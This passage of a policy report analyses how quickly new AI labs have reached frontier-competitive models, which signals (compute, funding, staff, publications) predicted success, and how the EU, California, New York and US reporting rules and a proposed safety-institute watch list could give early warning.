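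None of the six neolabs has released a competitive model yet, which looks like evidence that newcomers have become slower. It is weaker than it looks. Suppose that the neolabs had exactly the same chances as the ten older entrants, of which 10% had succeeded after 8.5 months, 20% after 12.9 months and 40% after 21.5 months. SSI has been observed past the last of these points, so its chance of still having nothing would be 60%. It would be 80% each for Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection, 90% each for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, and 100% for Discovery Loop. The chance that all six would have nothing by now is

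0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 ≈ 31%.

The neolabs could therefore be as fast as their predecessors and have been slightly unlucky. If they still have no competitive model by the end of 2027, that would be much harder to explain by chance. Some neolabs also aren't trying to release a competitive model soon. SSI planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, and Thinking Machines Lab wanted a good base model for customers to fine-tune.

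A change in press coverage could also explain part of the trend. Reporters now write about a start-up by famous researchers on the day it launches, often before it has hired a team. Its first public signal therefore comes earlier than it would for an unknown company doing the same work, which makes its lead time longer even if it is no slower.

### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch expects the neolabs to take far longer than the earlier entrants did. The next table converts its forecast dates into years since each lab's first public signal. The early date is the 10th percentile, so FutureSearch gives a lab a one in ten chance of success by then.

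| Lab | Early date, in years | Median, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| SSI | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | About 3.8 | About 10.9 |
| Discovery Loop | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| AMI Labs | About 4.8 | About 13.6 |

All four earlier successes took less than two years, so even the early dates in this table imply longer lead times than any of them had. If FutureSearch is right, the past lead times are almost useless for forecasting these six.

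The definition of success in FutureSearch (2026) doesn't explain much of the difference. It normally requires a place in the top five of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and applying a top-five rule to the older entrants gives nearly the same lead times as the seven-point rule. Claude was second in the Arena. Among the models Epoch AI has scored, Mistral Large and DeepSeek's V2 both ranked fifth on release, and Grok 3 ranked fourth in February 2025, 24 months after xAI's first signal.

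But reaching the top five was easier when there were fewer strong models. Yi-34B also ranked fifth in November 2023, though it was nine points behind GPT-4. Artificial Analysis now lists a model separately for each setting of how long it reasons, so a newcomer must beat several versions of each leader's model. By November 2026, versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held three of the top five places, according to FutureSearch. Meta, Moonshot and xAI were all outside the top ten. xAI's best model scored 35.5 when tenth place required 55.3, although in August its Grok 4.6 had been only 6.3 points behind the best model on the ECI. The two indices differ on how far behind xAI is, so a lab's forecast date depends partly on which index is used.

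The rest of the difference comes from assumptions about the obstacles neolabs face. FutureSearch assumes that a frontier model now requires a training run costing billions of dollars and several hundred megawatts of computing power. It expects the leading labs to keep improving quickly while the neolabs build their clusters, and notes that Anthropic has made its models harder to distil. FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* gives the company a 6% chance of reaching even the top ten before 2028, because it won't get its first large batch of Nvidia's new chips until early 2027.

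These assumptions are plausible, but DeepSeek's V2, which took about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, would have looked unlikely under the equivalent assumptions in 2023. FutureSearch's founder also believes that the investors backing neolabs are betting that progress in today's language models will level off. If it does, the level a new lab has to reach stops rising, and the forecast dates should move years earlier. The possibility of an acquisition moves them later, because FutureSearch treats a lab that another company buys as one that never succeeds. This is partly why Reflection's range ends in "never".

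In August 2026, FutureSearch's median estimate for SSI was early 2029. It is now April 2031. The only notable event in between was that a rumoured August release did not happen, and FutureSearch had already called that rumour "very weak evidence". In its later reasoning, FutureSearch mentions a shift of only "a few months", to reflect how hard it is for new labs to match the leaders' scale, which leaves most of the two-year change unexplained.

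## Which signals told likely successes from failures?

A forecaster needs signals that differ between entrants that will succeed and those that won't. The next table marks five kinds of signal for the eight developers with the fullest records. It covers the time before each developer's first competitive model, except that Inflection AI's record stops when its team left for Microsoft and the records of the last three developers in the table run to 30 November 2026. Signals marked "noticed" and "unnoticed" were all public, and a signal counts as noticed only if someone put it on record at the time.

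| Entrant | Compute | Money | People | Publications | Data | Competitive model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Noticed | Noticed | Unnoticed | Noticed | Unnoticed | Yes |
| Mistral | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Not public | Yes |
| xAI | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Not public | Not public | Yes |
| Anthropic | Unnoticed | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Unnoticed | Yes |
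| Inflection AI | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Not public | Not public | Arguable |
| TII | Unnoticed | Not public | Noticed | Unnoticed | Unnoticed | No |
| SSI | Not public | Noticed | Noticed | Not public | Not public | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Noticed | Not public | No |

Some marks are judgement calls. The publications column covers accounts of how a developer built its models, so xAI's Grok-1 announcement, which was mostly test scores, doesn't count. News outlets reported SSI's deals with Google and Nvidia but never its number of chips.

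Publications best separated successes from failures. Counting Inflection as a failure, outsiders had noticed the publications of three of the four successes and one of the four failures. They had noticed the money behind all four successes and three of the failures, so that signal was 1.3 times as common among successes. The same ratio was 1.5 for compute and 0.75 for people. The result for publications could easily be luck, since four developers picked at random from the eight would include at least three of the successes 24% of the time. Publications may also have drawn attention because the developer was already doing well. Jack Clark reviewed DeepSeek's papers partly because the models in them were good.

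### Is there a minimum amount of compute?

The next table gives the training compute of each entrant's first competitive model, or of its best-documented attempt. Most figures for closed models come from Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ operations.

| Entrant | Model | Chips reported | Training compute (operations) | Competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V2 | 10,000 A100s and some H800s | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
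| Mistral | Mistral Large | 1,536 H100s planned | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| xAI | Grok-2 | About 16,000 H100s rented | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude | Undisclosed | No estimate | Yes |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2.5 | 22,000 H100s planned | 0.8–1.0 × 10²⁵ | Arguable |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | Undisclosed | Just under 10²⁵ | Arguable |
| TII | Falcon-180B | Up to 4,096 A100s | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
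| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | Undisclosed | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No |

No minimum separates the successes from the rest. V2 took the least compute of any model in the table and was competitive, while Inkling took 11 times as much and was not. Part of that difference is timing, because the frontier had moved a long way by 2026. V2 and Falcon-180B make a fairer pair, since they came out only eight months apart. Developers do learn to get more from the same compute, and SemiAnalysis cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year. At that rate, V2's compute was worth

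1.0 × 10²⁴ × 4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

in September 2023, when Falcon-180B came out. That is still a third less than TII used.

A threshold low enough to include V2 would exclude nobody. A thousand H100s running at a third of their peak 16-bit speed could complete V2's training run in about five weeks, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.7 million. Every company in the earlier funding table had raised at least $100 million.

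Observers at the time put the minimum much higher. In 2023, people in the Chinese industry spoke of 10,000 A100s. When V3 came out in December 2024, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, said that a model of its level was supposed to need a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048, with about an eleventh of the GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A forecaster who applied the accepted minimum would have ruled out V3's training run.

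DeepSeek also had many more chips than it used for that run. According to SemiAnalysis, it had about 20,000 H100s and H800s, ten times the number in the V3 cluster, and developing multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months and a lot of GPU time. Spare chips for experiments may therefore matter more than the size of the final run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training improvements that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. But Barnett concluded that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such work dramatically, which suggests that developers can find many useful ideas on modest hardware.

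Outside estimates of compute are also rough. Epoch AI's 2025 list gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 3 and labels the figure high-precision, but Epoch AI has also published an estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶. The figure for Mistral Large comes from a reported training cost and a cloud provider's prices. Running at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, the 1,536 H100s in Mistral's memo would have needed about four months to do that much computation. Mistral released the model only about five months after renting the chips and also trained Mixtral in that time, so either it had more chips than it had planned or the estimate is too high.

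Often there is no information from which to estimate a model's training compute. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ operations and another 86 that might have been, but whose developers had not confirmed the details.

### Money and people

The share of successes hardly changes with the amount raised, but funding might still help to rank companies. One test is to pair each clear success with each company in the funding table that was not a clear success, and count how often the success had raised more. Among the eight companies founded before 2024, it had raised more in 11 to 13 of the 15 pairs, depending on how one reads some vague press figures, which is a decent ranking. With the six neolabs added, it had raised more in only 17 to 20 of 33 pairs, when chance would give 16 or 17.

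Funding rounds have grown so much that the comparison no longer works across years. Five of the six neolabs have already raised more than Anthropic had before it released Claude. Some of the neolabs may still succeed, which would improve the ranking, but investors and officials have to judge them now.

A ranking by venture capital leaves out DeepSeek because High-Flyer funded it. Funding was most informative for xAI, whose $6 billion round could buy 100,000 H100s, but that was really a signal about compute.

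Founders' experience training large models did not reliably predict how quickly a company would release one. Mistral's founders had worked on LLaMA and Chinchilla, and released a competitive model in eight and a half months. Some of Anthropic's founders had trained GPT-3, and the company had a first version of Claude within about a year of being announced. But Ilya Sutskever is also an author of the GPT-3 paper, and his company, SSI, has released nothing in 29 months.

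Developers with experienced leaders didn't reach a first model sooner either. Mistral, xAI, Inflection, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection and Anthropic, all led by people from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Meta, took between 3.5 and 21.5 months, with a median of 15.5. DeepSeek took 6.7 months with young recruits, and TII took 13 with help from LightOn. The comparison is biased against famous founders, because reporters start writing about them earlier, and against Anthropic, which held Claude back. Still, a forecaster relying on reputations would have ranked DeepSeek near the bottom.

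DeepSeek looked for ability in people who had no reputation yet. According to SemiAnalysis, it held recruitment events at Peking University and Zhejiang University, ignored candidates' credentials and allegedly offered the most promising salaries of over $1.3 million. Those salaries are hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report that DeepSeek's pay matched ByteDance's, unless they were rare exceptions. Either way, outsiders would have had to know the candidates to judge whether DeepSeek was hiring well.

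Experience seems to help most when founders repeat a job they have just done, as Mistral's founders did with small, efficient models. SSI's founders are trying something new, so their earlier work is a weaker guide to whether they will succeed.

### Publications and data

Whether a lab publishes is a poor guide to its success, since TII published as much about its methods as any entrant and fell behind, while xAI published very little and caught up. The details in a lab's papers can be a good guide, because a reader who knows a model's size and number of training tokens can estimate the compute and compare it with the results. TII used 3.8 times as much compute for Falcon-180B as DeepSeek did for V2, yet Falcon-180B was 14.5 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, while V2 was three points behind.

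A check Epoch AI ran on its own method shows how unusual V2 was. When developers don't disclose training compute, Epoch's researchers estimate it from a model's test scores. They checked this method on models whose compute they knew, estimating each model's compute from the others, and were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. V2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 4.6 times its true compute. That was the largest error among the results they list, although some of it may reflect tuning to popular benchmarks.

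That check came a year after V2, but readers could make an easier comparison in May 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about six times V2's compute, and SemiAnalysis had judged V2 the better model. The same kind of comparison counts against Thinking Machines Lab, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched its Inkling model with half the compute.

Outside estimates of later training stages are less reliable. Epoch AI used DeepSeek's R1 paper to estimate that the reinforcement learning on top of V3 cost about $1 million, and warned that one setting it had guessed could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000.

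Training data was seldom visible because collecting it leaves few traces. Developers filter data on their own machines and have little reason to tell competitors and copyright holders what they collected. Those that did disclose something usually gave the number of tokens, after training. Outsiders can learn little from that number. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion, and Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion. Data quality matters more, and even after reading V3's 53-page technical report, Epoch AI could say little about how DeepSeek had improved its data.

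### A rule, and a test on Xiaomi

These comparisons suggest a rule. A developer is a likely success once it meets two conditions:

- it has several thousand recent GPUs, or over a thousand H100s, to use for its own models
- it has released a model, or published results for one, that clearly beats others of similar size or compute.

The rule fits the older cases fairly well, which is expected because it was based on them. DeepSeek met both conditions with its Coder models, and Mistral met both with Mistral 7B, months before their competitive models. Anthropic probably met the first condition, and it met the second with its 2022 papers if readers believed its own assessment. xAI easily met the first, but Grok-1 only tied with models such as Inflection-1 on some tests, so the rule would have missed xAI. The rule would also have wrongly predicted success for Inflection and for TII, whose Falcon-40B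 led the open models in May 2023. Thinking Machines Lab fails the second condition, and SSI has nothing to test.

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, was not among the cases used to form the rule. On 21 September 2026 it released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* ranks it first of 114 comparable open-weight models. Franzen (2026), in *Better than DeepSeek*, called the result a "surprising upset" and noted that the model tied xAI's Grok 4.7 and beat DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash by seven points. It was still well short of the overall frontier, where fifth place required 54 points two months later. Xiaomi's success resembles Mistral's with Mixtral more than Anthropic's with Claude.

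Xiaomi formed its large-model team in April 2023 with 6,500 GPUs, according to TechNode (2024), and 1,200 research and development staff, according to TrendForce's *Xiaomi to Scale AI Capabilities with New 10,000-GPU Cluster Investment*. Little about the team suggested that it would try to build a frontier model. It concentrated on models small enough to run on a phone, including one with 1.3 billion parameters.

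Two reports in late December 2024 pointed to a larger AI effort at Xiaomi. On 20 December a Chinese newspaper reported that Xiaomi was recruiting Luo Fuli, a key developer of DeepSeek's V2, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi Is Building A GPU Cluster*. Six days later Jiemian reported that Xiaomi was building a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The English version, Wu's *Xiaomi accelerates AI push with 10,000-GPU cluster*, cited insiders who said that the project had been under way for several months and that the chief executive, Lei Jun, was closely involved. Xiaomi did not comment. Wu described clusters of that size as a basic requirement for leading models, but that same week DeepSeek published V3, which it said it had trained on 2,048 chips.

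Outsiders noticed Xiaomi's preparations immediately. On the day of the cluster report, Zhou's *Lei Jun launches a fierce attack on AI large models* (2024) linked the chips to Xiaomi's reorganisation and its hiring from outside. LB Select's *Xiaomi's ecosystem surges, Xiaomi rises over 6%, Kingsoft Cloud skyrockets over 40%* (2024) reported that the next day Xiaomi's shares rose by more than 6% at one point and those of Kingsoft Cloud, a company in its business network, by more than 40%. The difference suggests that investors expected Xiaomi to spend a lot on computing and were less interested in how good its models would be. On 30 December, TMTPost's *Xiaomi CEO Offers Multi-Million Salary to Recruit 95-Generation AI Genius* (2024) reported that Luo would lead a large-model team. Nobody quoted in this coverage seems to have forecast that the team would lead the open-weight rankings.

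If the insiders were right, Xiaomi met the first condition by the end of 2024, 21 months before MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Its first MiMo model, with 7 billion parameters, followed in April 2025. The technical paper, *MiMo* (2025), gives a training set of about 25 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the model took

6 × 7 billion × 25 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ operations,

almost exactly as much as V2. Xiaomi could evidently finish a training run of that size, but such a small model could not show how the team would handle one more than a hundred times larger.

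Luo confirmed her new job only on 12 November 2025, after a year of speculation, according to Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025). VnExpress' *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* also covered the news, so by then English readers could easily learn who was running MiMo.

On 11 March 2026 a Xiaomi model appeared anonymously on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and developers didn't recognise it. The model, called Hunter Alpha, had a trillion parameters and could read a million tokens at once. Baptista (2026) reported speculation in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* that it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer, thought its style of reasoning was the strongest evidence for this because such a style is hard to disguise. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests,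 disagreed because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's models. Nobody Baptista quoted suggested Xiaomi.

Xiaomi revealed the same day that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Luo's background at DeepSeek may explain the resemblance, or it may be a coincidence. She called the launch "a quiet ambush" and said that building R1 had shown her how to move fast.

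The second condition was arguably met that spring. Hunter Alpha had topped OpenRouter's usage rankings, but it was free, so its popularity was weak evidence of quality. In April, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus* reported that the model came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on coding tests that Xiaomi ran itself. Someone applying the rule would probably have expected a strong model from Xiaomi about five months before it led the open-weight rankings.

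Even then, chip counts would not have revealed the last stage of training. V2.6-Pro has the same number of parameters as V2.5-Pro, so much of the improvement may have come from later training. Franzen reports that Xiaomi put it through 30 large steps of reinforcement learning, covering about 750,000 attempts at long tasks, in under six days and for about $2.62 million. Updating the model accounted for 43.5% of that cost, and generating and grading the attempts accounted for the rest. It would have been hard to distinguish this training from ordinary use of the cluster using satellite images or power data.

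I chose Xiaomi knowing that it had succeeded, so I can use it only to test whether the rule misses a success. It is unknown how many false alarms the rule would raise among the other Chinese companies with 10,000 GPUs. If a hire could satisfy the second condition, an observer could have picked out Xiaomi in December 2024, because Luo had helped to build V2, the clearest example of a model that did well for its compute. But the same change would also have picked out Thinking Machines Lab and SSI, whose founders had helped to build OpenAI's models.

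## What does the record imply for early warning?

The four successful entrants released a competitive model 8.5 to 21.5 months after their first public signal. Whether that is enough warning depends on who gets it and what they want to do with it. The next table gives rough answers for four kinds of recipient, including AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

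| Recipient | With 6 months | With 12 months | With 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Request information and explain existing duties | Issue guidance or adjust a threshold | Pass a new law |
| Safety institute | Negotiate access and test the model before release | Recruit specialists and build new tests | Follow the developer through several models |
| Intelligence service | Brief officials on the public evidence | Study the company's suppliers and staff | Advise on export controls before the company buys its chips |
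| Rival lab | Look for bulk queries that suggest distillation | Change its release plans | Change its research plans |

New laws take the longest to put in place. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and after an amendment signed in March 2026 it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Mistral went from its seed round to a competitive model in less than half the time between the act's passage and its effective date. A regulator can therefore use a warning about a particular company only if existing law already lets it act.

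Warning rival labs early about a strong newcomer could also do harm, because they may rush their own releases. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race.

### Duties that would reveal an entrant

Governments have tried four reporting schemes that could bring a new developer to their attention.

| Scheme | Who must report | When | Status in December 2026 |
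|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations for the EU market | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Mostly on release or after an incident | In force since January 2026 |
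| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration for those above $500 million | Registration before developing a model | Registration due by 1 January 2027 |
| US reporting rule | American developers planning runs above 10²⁶ operations or very large clusters | Every quarter, six months ahead | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU scheme has the lowest threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers have to allocate chips before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute in advance, and the notice can arrive before training starts. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty covers models headed for the EU market, so a lab that plans to sell nothing in Europe has no clear reason to notify the Commission.

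The Commission also has ways to find models that nobody reports. It can designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and also lists a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

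In late August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The AI Office had evidently compiled its own list of developers, including some that had not come forward. However, the companies it contacted already had models on the market, so the requests came too late for early warning.

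California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's law requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it also requires developers to register. The registration portal opened in November 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it. The state will publish a list of registered developers, and privately held developers must name every owner of 5% or more, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that has to register.

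The register will contain almost no new entrants, because New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires only "large" frontier developers to register, meaning those that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a training run meant to exceed 10²⁶ operations. If its revenue is below the threshold, it only has to publish a short report on its own website when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

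An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act might have covered more of these developers. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the text signed in December 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in compute spending instead of using revenue. It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. DeepSeek's V3, at $5.576 million, would have been just over that amount, but OpenAI and DeepSeek dispute whether it counts as distilled. DeepSeek would also have needed to spend $100 million in total on covered models.

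### The American rule

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing very large models. The department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rule was still a proposal.

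The rule would have covered anyone in the United States who planned, within six months, to start a training run above 10²⁶ operations. It also covered anyone planning to acquire a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. In H100s, the cluster threshold is

10²⁰ ÷ (1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip) = 50,000 to 100,000 chips,

depending on whether one uses the chip's 8-bit or 16-bit speed. Each company would have sent a short email every quarter and then answered detailed questions within 30 days. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded either threshold, and that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

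xAI is the one entrant the rule would have caught early. Suppose it had been in force in the spring of 2024. The notice due on 15 April had to cover plans up to 15 October, and xAI switched on Colossus in early September. If xAI had already settled on the site, the government would have learned of the cluster about seven weeks before Memphis did and ten months before Grok 3. If it settled on the site only when work began in early May, its next notice was due on 15 July, almost six weeks after the public announcement.

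### Which past entrants would the schemes have caught?

The next table applies each scheme as if it had been in force at the time.

| Entrant and model | Training compute | EU | New York and California | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No, a Chinese company |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Barely, up to five months ahead | No | No, a French company |
| xAI's Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes, a month or more ahead | No | Through its cluster |
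| Anthropic's Claude | No estimate | Unknown | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Inflection-2.5 | 0.8–1.0 × 10²⁵ | Borderline | No | No |
| TII's Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Barely | No | No |
| SSI | Nothing released | Only if it plans to sell in the EU | No, it has no revenue | Yes, if a run or cluster is large enough |

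None of the schemes would have identified DeepSeek before its models came as a surprise. V3 was well below the EU threshold, since its 2.788 million GPU-hours come to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at a third of peak 16-bit speed. The Commission could have designated V2 after its experts issued an alert, but only once the model had been released. Even Inflection's planned 22,000 H100s were less than half the American rule's threshold.

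The thresholds are meant to identify the largest developers for supervision. Entrants typically start below the frontier in compute, and the most surprising ones stay there. Lowering the EU threshold to 10²⁴ operations would have narrowly covered V2, but also many models of no concern, because hardware and methods keep improving.

Of the four rules, only the American one could have revealed a lab like SSI. SSI could have afforded a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and the rule applied whether or not a company intended to release anything. Since January 2025, a well-funded American lab with no revenue or releases has had no comparable federal duty to tell the government about a training run, however large.

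The affiliate clause in New York's law treats entrants with rich owners differently from independent ones. In 2024, xAI earned little, but counting the revenue of X and Musk's other companies would probably have put it over the $500 million threshold. It would then have had to register before training Grok 3, about five months before the release, while an independent start-up with the same chips and revenue would not.

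### Proposals for better warning

The Cipher Brief proposes turning an existing small office for economic security and emerging technology, under the US Director of National Intelligence, into a Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The center would have authority to combine all sources of intelligence, plan collection and deal with companies. Analysts would also present a yearly assessment of key technologies to Congress and the public. The Cipher Brief also proposes loosening the rules on contact with American companies. Analysts face heavy bureaucratic hurdles when they want to talk to these companies because the agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection".

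The record is better evidence for more contact with industry than for a new centre. Cloud providers, chip sellers and rival labs repeatedly had information about entrants before the public did. Microsoft reportedly noticed in the autumn of 2024 bulk queries that it linked to DeepSeek, and CoreWeave knew how many chips Mistral was renting. But companies' claims can be self-interested. OpenAI told officials in 2024 that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and a lab that wants lighter rules or tighter export controls has reason to exaggerate its lead or the threat. A centre would need staff who could check such claims by testing models themselves.

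A yearly assessment would also be too slow. DeepSeek released R1 eight and a half months after V2. A report finished in April 2024 would have been too early to cover V2, and the next one would have come out after the stock market drop that followed R1.

Customer checks by cloud providers would cover new developers that rent their chips. Providers would have to verify the identity of large customers and tell the government when one rents more than a set number of chips. Such a rule could have covered Mistral, which rented from CoreWeave, as well as TII (Amazon), xAI (Oracle) and SSI (Google). It would have missed High-Flyer, which owned its machines.

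A reporting threshold is difficult to set because one low enough to include the 500 GPUs on which Mistral trained its first model would also include many film studios and drug companies. Customers can also split an order between providers or use one in another country. Providers object to disclosing their clients' business, and foreign clients might take theirs elsewhere. A more modest rule would require a report only when a customer connects over a thousand recent chips for weeks at a time, as a training run does. That would have covered the cluster in Mistral's memo but not the training of Mistral 7B.

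Public tracking of data centres requires no paperwork, but a survey like Epoch AI's could have found only xAI among the older entrants. Tracking is better suited to checking claims about known companies, such as what Musk has said about Colossus 2.

### A worked watch list

A standing watch list would use public information that others have already gathered. A safety institute would be a sensible choice to maintain it, because it can test the models that come out. The version below uses the previous section's two conditions, on chips and results, as its steps.

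| Level | What puts an organisation there | Review | What the institute does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | A public plan to train general-purpose models from scratch, plus $100 million or a parent able to pay | Every three months | Read its papers, filings and job advertisements |
| Watched | Evidence of several thousand recent GPUs, or over a thousand H100s, for its own models | Every month | Write to the company and ask about its plans |
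| Likely | A model or results clearly better than others of similar size or compute, or a cluster of 50,000 H100s | Every week, and on any release | Test its models, ask for early access to the next one and warn officials |

The cluster exception exists because the rule would otherwise have missed xAI, so the exception is no evidence that the list would work on new cases. An organisation comes off the list after two years without new evidence. It also comes off if most of its technical team leaves, and the institute then follows the team to its new employer. State awards and addresses do not put an organisation on the list. The Jamestown Foundation expects the next surprise to come from a company with connections like DeepSeek's, but far too many Chinese companies have such connections to list them all.

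DeepSeek would have joined the list on 17 April 2023, when Yicai Global reported High-Flyer's plan in English. It would have moved to "watched" on 23 May, when Waves published the chip counts, if someone at the institute read Chinese. Its Coder models and the paper about them would have moved it to "likely" between November 2023 and January 2024, four to six months before V2 and at least a year before R1.

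**Mistral** would have joined the list on 13 June 2023 with its seed round. Eight days later, the leaked memo would have moved it to "watched", at least provisionally, since the founders had not yet rented the chips. The release of Mistral 7B would have moved it to "likely" on 27 September, five months before Mistral Large. Without the leak, Mistral would have gone from the bottom level to the top in a single day. With quarterly reviews, the move to "likely" could still have gone unnoticed for weeks if nobody had checked the list when a listed company released something.

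**Inflection AI** would have been "watched" by June 2023 because of its $1.3 billion funding round and planned cluster. Its own test results would probably have made it "likely" by March 2024, but its team left for Microsoft within two weeks. As a forecast of a lasting competitor, this would have been a false alarm. But if a safety institute had tested Inflection-2.5, it would have examined a model that may have been close to GPT-4 and learned something about the team that was about to run Microsoft's consumer AI.

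The list would have given little information about release dates. DeepSeek would have been rated "likely" for at least a year before R1, but no one could have said when R1 would come. That is enough for a safety institute to make contact and prepare tests, though an investor or a minister would want a date.

### Costs and side effects

False alarms would be common at the bottom of the list. Of the 14 companies in the earlier funding table, three to five released a model near the frontier. Acting on every listed company is therefore justified only if the benefit in each case that matters is roughly three to five times the burden of acting on one company. Reading a paper or sending an email easily meets that standard, but an inspection or an export ban probably does not.

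The list itself would be cheap. Suppose it has 60 organisations, with 45 listed, 12 watched and three likely, and reviews take one, two and four hours respectively:

45 × 4 × 1 + 12 × 12 × 2 + 3 × 52 × 4 ≈ 1,100 hours a year,

or a little over half of one analyst's working time. Testing the models would cost more, but the institute would do much of that anyway.

Legal duties put the burden on companies instead. The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year, or at least 333 hours for each of up to 15 companies. That is trivial for Google but a serious distraction for a lab of 20 people. New York's revenue test spares small firms, but it also exempts the companies an early-warning system most needs to find. A less burdensome compromise would copy only the first step of the Commerce rule, the quarterly email, and ask detailed questions only of companies whose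 answers raise concerns.

A watch list could also discourage the publications it depends on. Much of what outsiders knew about DeepSeek came from its own papers and Liang Wenfeng's interviews, and a company that gets a new legal duty each time it publishes will publish less. It is safer to attach duties to compute, which a developer uses whether or not it publishes, and to let the watch list trigger only voluntary contact. The EU has a similar incentive problem, because it exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not once they exceed its threshold for systemic risk.

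Publishing an official list of likely frontier developers would be a mistake. It could move share prices, as the news of Xiaomi's planned cluster did, and start-ups would want to be on it to impress investors.

Some entrants will learn to disclose little, as a few already have. Liang gave the size of High-Flyer's clusters in 2023, but DeepSeek has never published its total number of chips. SSI publishes nothing, and Xiaomi tested a trillion-parameter model anonymously before revealing that it was the developer. A company could also keep a training run just under a reporting threshold, or train several smaller models and combine them.

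An entrant finds it harder to keep secrets from the people it deals with, including investors, landlords, chip suppliers, former colleagues and its own staff. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and the AI Office accepts confidential reports, so staff can report what they know. A sensible watch list would also treat silence after a large funding round as a reason to keep a company listed. On that basis, SSI would have stayed listed since it raised its first billion dollars in September 2024, though the list would not have shown how good its models are.
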